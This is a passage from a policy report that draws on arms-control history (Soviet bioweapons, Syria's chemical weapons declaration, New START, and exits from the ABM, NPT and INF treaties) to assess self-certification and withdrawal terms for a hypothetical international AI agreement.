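Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Their other duties include destroying any such weapons they have and helping nobody else to make them (United Nations, 2025). The yearly returns stem from a 1986 agreement to exchange information on certain facilities and activities to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. As with the yearly reports under the landmine ban, there are no routine inspections to check the returns.

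The submission rate rose steadily over the decade to 2025, according to CBW Events, which suspects that some states still don't submit returns because they don't see what the returns achieve. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many returns, since each state decides whether to publish its own. A false return is unlikely to be exposed when few people can read it and even fewer study it. Members were still discussing transparency in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

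The Soviet Union belonged to the convention from the start and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a military accident, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

Defectors eventually exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

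The Soviet case is weaker evidence against self-reports than Wasil and colleagues suggest, because there were no yearly returns for most of those years. Until the late 1980s, the Soviet Union deceived the other members simply by staying in the convention. The case is better evidence of what foreign governments can discover without access.

The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted fourteen years between the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force and its exposure by Pasechnik's defection. If the chance of exposure had been 50 per cent a year, a violator would have had about one chance in 16,000 of lasting that long. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 23 per cent. A single case can't establish the annual chance of exposure, but this one fits 10 per cent far better than 50 per cent.

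Exposure also brought little punishment. Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow privately, and by the time Yeltsin confessed, the Soviet Union, which had broken the promise, no longer existed.

### Syria's declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A state that joins must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories, and inspectors then confirm their destruction. Article VI of the convention also requires yearly declarations about relevant chemicals and facilities, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025).

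By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared activities for 2025, and 6 more had reported that they had nothing to declare (OPCW, 2026). The year before, the figures were 69 and 7. Some of the convention's 193 members have no relevant industry, so these figures are not compliance rates.

Inspectors routinely visit industrial sites. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that would bring the number of these visits back to 241 in 2027. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues explain that the suspected state may not refuse the inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notice.

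Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a suspected chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta that American intelligence estimated had killed more than 1,000 people. It was trying to avoid air strikes by the United States and its allies, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The last of them left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 inspectors had verified that all of them had been destroyed.

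So Syria's declaration, though false, led to the removal of a large arsenal. It also falsely reassured some people, as critics of self-certification fear. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025) describes claims on social media that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had vouched only for the destruction of what Syria had declared. But by October 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's Chemical Weapons*, the United States and others had been reporting for years that Syria had probably not declared everything.

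#### What the inspectors could find

Doubts about Syria's declaration arose quickly, and in April 2014, six months after Syria submitted it, the OPCW's director-general set up a Declaration Assessment Team to test it. The team's experts studied documents and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* page lists more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews, 40 site visits and 160 samples.

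The samples were valuable because chemicals leave traces. Syria had declared that one of its production facilities had never made chemical weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the team reviewed everything it had gathered since 2014 and concluded that the facility had produced nerve agents or loaded them into weapons. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes at second hand a confidential report on a disputed underground site near Damascus, which may be the same place. Samples there revealed sarin in equipment for mixing the agent and filling missiles, according to that report. The Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete* reports that by March 2021 the team's samples had also shown signs of three warfare agents that Syria had not declared.

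Under this pressure Syria amended its declaration 17 times. It admitted to another production facility, four research and development facilities, work on five more warfare agents and several thousand more munitions. In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible" and that some new information contradicted its earlier statements. Syria often said that original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them.

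The experts could make this much progress because Syria had made specific claims. If it had filed A's certificate, a single sentence stating that it had complied, sarin residue would still have been incriminating. But the inspectors would have had no list of buildings to start from and no successive versions of Syria's account to compare, which mattered because its changes of story were part of the evidence against it.

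The missing documents are another reason for A to give B hashes of its training records each January, because A could not then credibly claim years later that the records had never existed.

#### What they could not find

The assessment team did not recover the main hidden weapons while Bashar al-Assad ruled Syria, and the strongest evidence of them in those years came from chemical attacks. By 2023 OPCW investigators had confirmed the use of chlorine in 14 cases, and of sulphur mustard and sarin in three cases each. Investigators attributed two of the mustard attacks to the Islamic State. But a joint OPCW and UN inquiry held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, and OPCW investigators later attributed two sarin attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force.

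In 2018 the convention's members concluded from Syria's use of chemical weapons that it had failed to declare and destroy them all. Al-Bab points out that Syria might have kept undeclared sarin or started making it again. Either would violate the convention, but only stocks hidden in 2013 would mean that the declaration was false when Syria signed it.

The hidden weapons began to turn up in May 2026, about seventeen months after rebels overthrew Assad. Inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used in the 2017 attacks and some of the rockets were of the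 type that hit Ghouta in August 2013. The rockets suggest Syria hid part of its original arsenal. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026), a commentary published by a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

How long the lie lasted therefore depends on what counts as coming to light:

| Date | What had happened | Time since the declaration |
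|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | the OPCW sent experts to investigate gaps | 6 months |
| by November 2017 | an international inquiry held Syria responsible for a sarin attack | 4 years |
| April 2021 | members suspended some of Syria's rights | 7½ years |
| May 2026 | inspectors found hidden munitions | 12½ years |

Syria's account of its chemical weapons is still incomplete. It had declared 26 locations connected with them, and by May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. OPCW inspectors had visited more than 20 of these. Of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about the declaration since 2014, 19 remained open. Some evidence may be permanently lost. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the Syrian authorities had reported them, and the army opened an investigation.

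In October 2026 Syria's foreign minister said that his government had corrected the declaration in June by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons, according to the state news agency SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a completely accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that he blamed Israeli air strikes and the wider conflict in the region for some of the difficulty.

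### New START before and after the inspections

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Wasil and colleagues explain that its predecessor, START I, had allowed each side to station inspectors permanently at certain sites to check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a weapon covered by the treaty. New START relied on data exchanges and periodic visits instead. Wasil and colleagues suggest that permanent monitoring cost too much and that the two governments had come to trust each other more.

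Periodic visits can still make lying risky. Suppose that one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, and that inspectors examined one missile at random on each visit. Eighteen visits a year would miss every altered missile about 15 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁸), leaving about an 85 per cent chance of exposure. The real chance was lower because not every visit involved a missile loaded with warheads, but it was probably still far above any chance B would have of catching A by reading certificates.

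For almost twelve years, the United States did not formally accuse Russia of violating New START. The two sides had a joint commission for questions about compliance, and a similar commission had helped settle disputes under START I. The clean record could mean that Russia was honest or that it expected inspectors to catch any violations. The difference hardly mattered to American officials, because they could check Russia's compliance either way.

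The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia declined to resume them, then formally halted them in August 2022. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, because it had refused to reschedule inspections and the joint commission had not met since October 2021. President Vladimir Putin announced in February that Russia would suspend its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June.

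American officials could observe all of these violations from Washington because they knew that no inspector had been allowed in and no meeting had taken place. They could not count Russia's deployed warheads as easily, and Wasil and colleagues note that the loss of verification made it harder to confirm that either side was keeping to the limits.

Both governments said they would keep to New START's limits despite the suspension. For the next three years, the treaty came closer to the agreement between A and B than any other arrangement between major powers described here, because each rival stated that it was observing the limits and neither admitted the other's inspectors. But they had two advantages that A and B would lack. Years of inspections had given each side a detailed picture of the other's forces, and satellites could be used to watch for new silos, bombers and submarines.

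That picture was becoming out of date. Suppose an American analyst was certain that Russia was complying when inspections stopped in 2020, and thought there was a 5 per cent chance each year that it would begin to exceed the limits. Without new evidence, the analyst should have been only about 74 per cent confident of compliance after six years. The treaty expired in February 2026, before inspections had resumed, ending both its limits and each side's right to inspect the other's forces.

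The suspension still gave the United States a warning that A's certificate would not give B. When a treaty includes inspections, a state that wants to hide something usually has to turn inspectors away, and the other side then knows that its information is no longer reliable. Syria did much the same in 2021 when it refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert, and formal consultations stopped. Such a refusal doesn't prove cheating, since Putin had a political reason to close Russia's bases whether or not he was hiding anything. Under the model agreement, A could begin cheating without having to refuse a request from B, because B has no right to make one.

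### What exposed the lies, and what it cost

Inspectors were the quickest to find something wrong. They seriously doubted Syria's declaration within six months, and nuclear inspectors had once caught North Korea in a false declaration. Finding what Syria was hiding took much longer. A state can answer or evade questions about a declared building for years without revealing a warehouse it never declared.

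In both the Soviet and the Syrian cases, the fullest admissions came from a new government. Yeltsin had no reason to protect the Soviet leadership's reputation, and Syria's new rulers had fought against Assad. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the new government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June. A ruler who expects to stay in power may not worry much about what his successors will find in the files. And if a violation had already given A a decisive lead, B would gain little from learning about it after A's government had fallen.

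AI might advance too fast for this kind of exposure to come in time. In Gan's example, the leader had to discover a secret programme within twelve months, before the follower could catch up. The first doubts about Syria would have come soon enough, but the attribution of a sarin attack, the suspension and the discovery of the weapons would all have been years late. If A and B want to rely on early doubts, they need to agree in advance on what B may do when A's answers raise them, because proof would often come too late.

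Insiders might be more likely to expose false declarations about AI, because frontier developers employ many people who can change jobs or talk to journalists, whereas Soviet weapons scientists had to defect. But the Syrian investigators also relied on sarin residue and the aftermath of attacks, and a secret AI model might leave much less evidence. A developer could delete the model, and A could gain an advantage by using it for research without outsiders noticing.

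Syria's punishments followed its use of chemical weapons more than its false declarations. Flatoff notes that the United States launched air strikes after the chemical attacks of 2017 and 2018. In 2020, after investigators had attributed the March 2017 attacks to the Syrian air force, the OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and answer the open questions. Syria did none of this, and members then suspended its right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to any state, according to Newsday (2026). They restored its voting rights in July 2026.

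For the seven years before that, Syria had faced little beyond more questions about its known omissions. The joint inquiry that blamed it for the 2017 sarin attack ended that November because the Security Council could not agree to renew its mandate. The argument continued even after the discovery of the munitions, with Russia's delegate telling the Security Council that the OPCW had been too quick to assign blame and had "long ago compromised itself".

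Powerful states are even harder to punish. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, accuses Russia of a nerve-agent attack in England in 2018 and of using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian forces. Russia denies such charges. Britain was still asking other members to support an OPCW effort to identify who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine. A and B would probably be just as hard to punish.

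Both weapons conventions also contain a withdrawal clause, but neither the Soviet Union nor Syria used it. They kept the diplomatic benefits of membership and lied, as the model predicts when exposure is unlikely or the penalty is light. Russia also had the right to withdraw from New START but instead suspended its participation, which let it avoid inspections while the treaty remained in force.

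### The lies that nobody has found

We know of the false declarations discussed so far only because someone discovered them, so the record looks more encouraging than it should. Suppose twenty states file false declarations. Ten are careless and have a 30 per cent chance of exposure each year. The other ten are careful and have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, about ten careless states and two careful ones will have been exposed. A historian would know of twelve lies, most of them exposed within a few years, and might conclude that liars usually get caught, because the eight undetected states would be missing from the record.

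Nobody knows how many such states there are. A clean record could mean that members complied or that they hid their violations well, and the two are hardest to tell apart where nobody inspects. The Biological Weapons Convention may therefore seem to have few violators partly because it has no means of finding them. By contrast, there is a long public list of Syria's omissions under the Chemical Weapons Convention because inspectors had the right to ask questions. Finding more lies under a treaty with inspections doesn't show that inspections encourage lying.

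The known cases of false declaration are also far from a random sample. Historians learned much of what they know about the Soviet programme because the Soviet Union collapsed, and inspectors reached the hidden Syrian sites because Assad fell. If stable governments keep their archives closed, their successful deceptions are especially likely to be missing from the record.

States also choose which agreements to join, so the warning from Downs and colleagues about easy promises applies to inspected treaties too. A government without chemical weapons, for example, gives up little by accepting chemical inspections. Syria is an exception because it joined under the threat of air strikes, and inspectors had much more trouble with it than with states that had joined freely.

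The checks that governments choose also depend on trust. If Wasil and colleagues are right about New START, the two governments accepted lighter monitoring partly because relations had improved. Better relations may also have made cheating rare, in which case the good years of New START would not show that its terms could restrain governments that distrusted each other. The inspections ended once relations broke down over Ukraine.

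If fear of nuclear weapons led states to accept inspections, as Finke argues, it also gave them more reason to keep their promises. Some of the compliance seen under inspections may therefore have come from that fear rather than from the inspections. Less frightened governments might comply less, even under identical rules.

A and B have agreed to certificates without inspections. Their reasons may be harmless, such as protecting commercial secrets or military sites, but a state that planned to cheat would also have preferred those terms. B should therefore be cautious about using the record of inspected treaties to judge A, especially if A insisted on leaving inspectors out.

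## What security exits have done, and how much warning an AI exit would need

The Soviet Union and Syria could have left their weapons conventions lawfully, but they stayed and lied. Other governments have used withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty banned. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after inspectors found discrepancies in its declaration. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had been cheating. All three treaties contained a supreme-interests clause. A or B might want to leave for any of the same reasons.

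| Exit | Notice given | Took effect | Stated grounds | What the leaver did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | missile threats from terrorists and "rogue" states | began building interceptor silos 2 days later |
| North Korea, NPT | 12 March 1993, suspended in June, revived 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003, by its own account | hostile American policy and biased inspectors | tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |
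| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russian violation | tested a formerly banned type of missile 16 days later |

### Leaving for a new capability

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. Finke compares the treaty to a limit on AI because both sides gave up a possible military advantage and restricted future technology as well as existing weapons.

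In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because he wanted a national missile defence. He said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and argued that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. He didn't accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but didn't contest his right to make it. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the president needed Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case. No outside body ever decided whether the events he cited were "extraordinary", as the treaty's withdrawal clause required.

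The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty caused no immediate crisis. In May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. A government deciding whether to leave could hardly have weighed consequences sixteen years away.

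An AI treaty might well end this way, with one state leaving openly because it wants to build something the treaty forbids. Finke would include an exit clause in an AI agreement to deal with threats from states outside it, which is close to the reason Bush gave. Yet Finke lists the ABM exit among the controversial uses that make him wary of such clauses. It is hard to write a clause that permits the exits he would allow and prevents the ones that worry him, because a state that wants a new weapon can usually cite a threat from outside the treaty.

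### Leaving when caught

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it had declared. In February 1993 the inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from plutonium separation. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It accused the inspectors of bias and objected to a military exercise by the United States and South Korea.

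The three months' notice gave diplomats time to talk. (Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X, quoted in full in Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, requires three.) American and North Korean officials met in New York, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 the United States promised to arrange two new reactors and a supply of fuel oil in return for a freeze on plutonium production.

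In the model of A's choices, a state loses 50 if B catches it cheating. North Korea's example suggests that the loss could be much smaller if the state can respond by threatening to leave. North Korea's threat shifted the dispute from its past conduct to whether it would stay, which was more urgent for everyone else.

The suspension also left North Korea able to resume its withdrawal later. The 1994 deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had used up all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. According to Finke, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons.

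Whether North Korea validly withdrew from the treaty remains disputed. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, and that the United States and other states consider North Korea to be violating the treaty. If North Korea never validly left, its later nuclear tests were violations, but that did not stop it from testing.

A and B could close the one-day loophole by requiring a party that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. They could also state that leaving doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier violations. The Security Council affirmed that principle for the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009, six years after North Korea's exit. Both changes would matter more if the agreement had inspectors, because without them B is unlikely to catch A the way the IAEA caught North Korea.

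### Leaving because the other side cheated

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Their inspection rights under the treaty ended in 2001. After that, each relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance, as A and B would.

According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States accused it publicly in July 2014 and pressed it for years to return to compliance. Russia denied the charge and said that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice. Neither side changed its position in that time, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

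Those dates are discouraging for B. If the American account is right, Russia had been cheating for about a decade when the United States left, and about five of those years came after the public accusation. Leaving was also a poor punishment, because it freed Russia to deploy openly what it had allegedly built in secret. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which was outside the treaty, had many missiles of the banned kind.

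Russia said in 2019 that it would not deploy missiles of the kind banned by the INF Treaty in any region unless the United States did so first, and it abandoned that promise in August 2025. A footnote to *Article XV*, the withdrawal article in a treaty text related to the draft by the research institute MIRI, states that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF Treaty, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.

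An injured state doesn't always have to wait for its notice to run out. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one side materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other can suspend or end it. But a breach can be hard to prove. Russia denied its violation even though American officials could describe a particular missile and its tests. If B had only an informant's word that A had skipped some safeguards, it might prefer the supreme-interests clause, which requires no proof. A long notice period would then restrain B while A, if B was right, went on cheating.

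In all three cases, the withdrawing country prepared before its formal exit, and the other side could see much of the preparation. Crews began clearing the Alaskan site for American interceptors in August 2001, months before Bush gave notice. Congress authorized work on a ground-launched missile more than a year before the INF notice, and the treaty allowed research as long as nobody built or flew one. North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium, and inspectors had been watching them for years.

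### How common exits are and how long notice runs

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Almost all of the human rights agreements had them, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the treaties in the sample had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties.

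A later count in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of agreements and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or expiry date.

Where a treaty requires notice, the period is most often twelve or six months, according to Helfer. A and B's three months is shorter than that, but it matches the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START. Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving reasons, though the NPT and some other arms-control treaties require an explanation. A typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs.

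Helfer also counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Those withdrawals came from only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5 per cent, an average of about eight each. Many were harmless, because states often leave an old treaty when they join its replacement. So governments don't usually leave a treaty just because it has an exit clause, but these figures are weak evidence about a treaty between two rivals over a fast-moving technology. The ABM and INF treaties are a less reassuring comparison, because the United States withdrew from both.

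Some treaties control the timing of an exit in other ways. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member may leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which no member could leave in its first three years. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The waiting period and a further year's notice delayed the exit until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined within months, and the United States gave notice again in 2025.

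Koremenos and Nau found that waiting periods tend to be longer where a treaty has a "commitment problem", roughly, where a government may later be tempted to abandon a policy it now wants to lock in. An AI treaty would have this problem too. A president who wanted restraint might like a three-year waiting period because it would stop a successor from leaving quickly, but it could also bind both countries if a country outside the treaty caught up with them in the second year.

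Another type of clause on Helfer's list allows withdrawal only at fixed intervals. A and B could use such a clause to link withdrawal to the certificate. For example, they might allow a party to leave only on 1 July, after it has signed its January certificate and answered questions about the previous year. A state that had just cheated would then have to lie in writing before it could leave lawfully. In a real emergency, though, a state would probably leave without waiting for the permitted date.

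### What the AI drafts require

Finke based his four months' notice on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre to house them. His reasoning is that members should be free to respond before that state overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take twelve months. Finke chose the shorter figure. He places four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 treaties that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those treaties require longer notice.

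Four months may be shorter than Finke's scenario requires. An outsider that finishes construction still has to train a model. If training took three months, the members could wait seven months before the outsider had one. Finke also assumes that the members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth. Tracking chip sales might help them do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

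If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. His agreement would last only five years, with a possible two-year extension, so members wouldn't be giving up their freedom permanently. But he acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare for a race.

He supports leaving out the clause by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty let any party end it without giving a reason, on two years' notice and no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the earliest permitted date. (Finke's appendix puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years.) Several members had built ships over the agreed sizes before it ended. The treaty's record supports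 a long notice period and a guaranteed minimum term better than it supports having no exit.

MIRI's terms are much harder on a state that wants to leave. *Article XV* starts with the usual supreme-interests wording and requires twelve months' notice to an international agency. During that year, the state must help the agency certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. The other members may still take "Protective Actions" against it afterwards if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

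| | Model agreement | Finke | MIRI-related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| What the leaver must hand over | nothing | nothing | chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Freedom to build frontier AI afterwards | yes | yes | no |

A state that left on these terms would give up its membership but still be bound by most of the restrictions. The text uses the language of the 1963 clause but removes a government's main reason for invoking it.

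Other treaties have obligations that continue after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, Huikuri's strictest example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. Foreign investors can take the state to arbitration if it breaks that obligation. The members of an AI treaty would have to enforce the continuing terms themselves, perhaps against a nuclear power.

One of the people who wrote the MIRI draft said in an online discussion that he has little confidence in its specific withdrawal terms, because the group has no special expertise in the subject. He expected governments to negotiate them heavily. The twelve-month notice period is therefore a starting point for bargaining rather than a careful estimate of how much warning other states need.

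Notice also serves different purposes in the two proposals. Finke's four months is an upper limit, because an outsider might overtake a member that had to wait longer. MIRI's twelve months is closer to a lower limit, because the agency needs time to find and disable the departing state's chips. No single notice period can serve both purposes if an outsider could overtake a member in four months and inspectors need twelve to finish.

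### What each side could do with the time

Suppose A gives notice on 1 February 2028. In three months, A's developers could prepare data, do practice runs with small models and sign contracts for electricity, all without breaking the safeguards rule. B could ask for talks, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993, and tell its own developers to get ready. A very fast builder could finish a new data centre within four months of the notice. Within twelve months, the government of A or B might have changed, and either side might have a gigawatt site.

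Whether notice protects B depends on what A did beforehand and on whether A obeys the treaty during the notice period. The two examples below of how A might get ahead assume that a frontier training run takes three months.

- **A builds early.** A has already built the data centre it needs, which the agreement allows, and it obeys the rule until its notice expires. B has no spare facility and takes twelve months to build one. With three months' notice, A finishes its model in month 6 and B in month 15. With twelve months' notice, both start training in month 12 and finish together.
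- **A trains in secret.** Both states already have the data centres they need, but A starts training on the day it gives notice and finishes in month 3. B obeys the treaty until the notice expires, so it finishes in month 6 with three months' notice and in month 15 with twelve.

| Notice | A's lead if it builds early | A's lead if it trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |
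| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | none | 12 months |

A longer notice period helps B if A starts building early, but leaves B worse off if A trains in secret. The largest of these leads would be longer than the seven-month gap that Finke assumes between American and Chinese models. If B could build in four months instead of twelve, A would gain one month by building early under the model agreement and nothing under the longer notice periods.

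B could also protect itself by detecting A's construction early. If B saw it nine months before A gave notice and started its own at once, three months' notice would be enough to remove A's lead. Each month of earlier warning would help B as much as an extra month of notice. But B would have to recognize what the construction was for. That was obvious with the interceptor silos in Alaska, but a data centre built for a chatbot looks much like one built for a forbidden training run. If B started building in response to an innocent data centre, A might think that B was preparing to leave.

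Secret training is probably the greater danger between the United States and China, since both already have large data centres. It may also take much less than three months. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days if they worked together efficiently. A state with that many chips could finish such a run within any of the three notice periods. B would therefore need to know how A was using its chips during the notice period, which satellite photographs of buildings wouldn't show.

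The certificate doesn't help B here, because it comes too late. If A gives notice on 1 February 2028 and leaves on 1 May, its certificate for 2028 wouldn't be due until January 2029, when A is no longer a party. Nobody would certify what A did from January to April, the months in which it had most reason to start early. With twelve months' notice, A would have to sign one more certificate before leaving, covering eleven of the twelve months. A and B could get a similar result with a short notice period by requiring a closing certificate on the day of exit. But that certificate would still be unchecked, and A would have less need of B's trust by then.

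Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods tend to be longer where states are tempted to cheat, which seems to favour twelve months for AI. A twelve-month notice period makes sense in MIRI's draft, where inspectors could watch A's data centres during that time. It makes less sense for A and B as they stand, because if neither can see what the other is doing, a long notice period mainly binds whichever state is more honest.

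### Whether strict terms would keep states out

Helfer warns that if leaving is too difficult, states may refuse to join, or may join and then break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected. Peacock and colleagues explain that, in theory, long notice alone could even encourage states to join, because it also protects them against sudden exits by others. But waiting a year to leave is a small burden compared with giving up a chip industry.

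Suppose membership is worth 10 to A in normal circumstances, but there is a one-in-five chance that circumstances will change and A will want to leave. If A can then leave freely and neither gains nor loses anything, joining is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8.

Under MIRI's terms, A might lose 100 by leaving, so it would stay even when it wanted to go. If it loses 30 by staying unwillingly, joining is worth 8 − (0.2 × 30), or 2, and A still signs. If it loses 60, joining is worth −4, and A refuses unless remaining outside would be even worse.

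The MIRI drafter argues that staying outside would be worse than joining. He imagines a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips and leaders who are seriously worried about superintelligence. A country could join and keep access to chips for running existing models, or it could stay out and risk losing that access or having the coalition disrupt its AI projects. For a country that imports all its chips, this is a plausible reason to accept strict exit terms.

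The threat of being cut off from AI works less well on the United States and China, the two countries that would have to start the coalition, because nobody can credibly make it until both have joined. A critic in the same discussion asked why a superpower would hand over power that it could never take back. The drafter's answer depends on how frightened the superpower's leaders are. Leaders who cared a great deal about the exit terms would probably not sign, but if they were frightened enough to sign, they might not care much about those terms.

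Even if A did sign, a strict exit would be risky without inspectors. In the earlier model, a state that valued leaving at 2 and cheating at 5 stayed and lied. Making exit less attractive would not change that choice, and it could lead other states to do the same. MIRI relies on inspectors to make cheating unattractive. If A and B copied its exit terms without its inspectors, they would have more members signing false certificates, or no members at all.

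A milder condition might be easier to accept. In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could write a similar condition into their sales contracts, requiring a buyer that left an AI treaty to return the chips. The condition would not cover chips that a country had made itself, and an exporter would still have to persuade a state that had just left the treaty to send back its most valuable computers.

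## Agreements that joined recurring reports to an exit or exemption

Five arrangements combined a recurring report with either a right to withdraw or an exemption on security grounds, which makes them the closest precedents for A and B. They are closer than the ABM and INF treaties, because no yearly certificate played a part when the United States left those. The five differ in who signs the report and who can show that the signer is wrong.

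| Arrangement | Subject and interval of the report | Who signs | Who can contradict the signer | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
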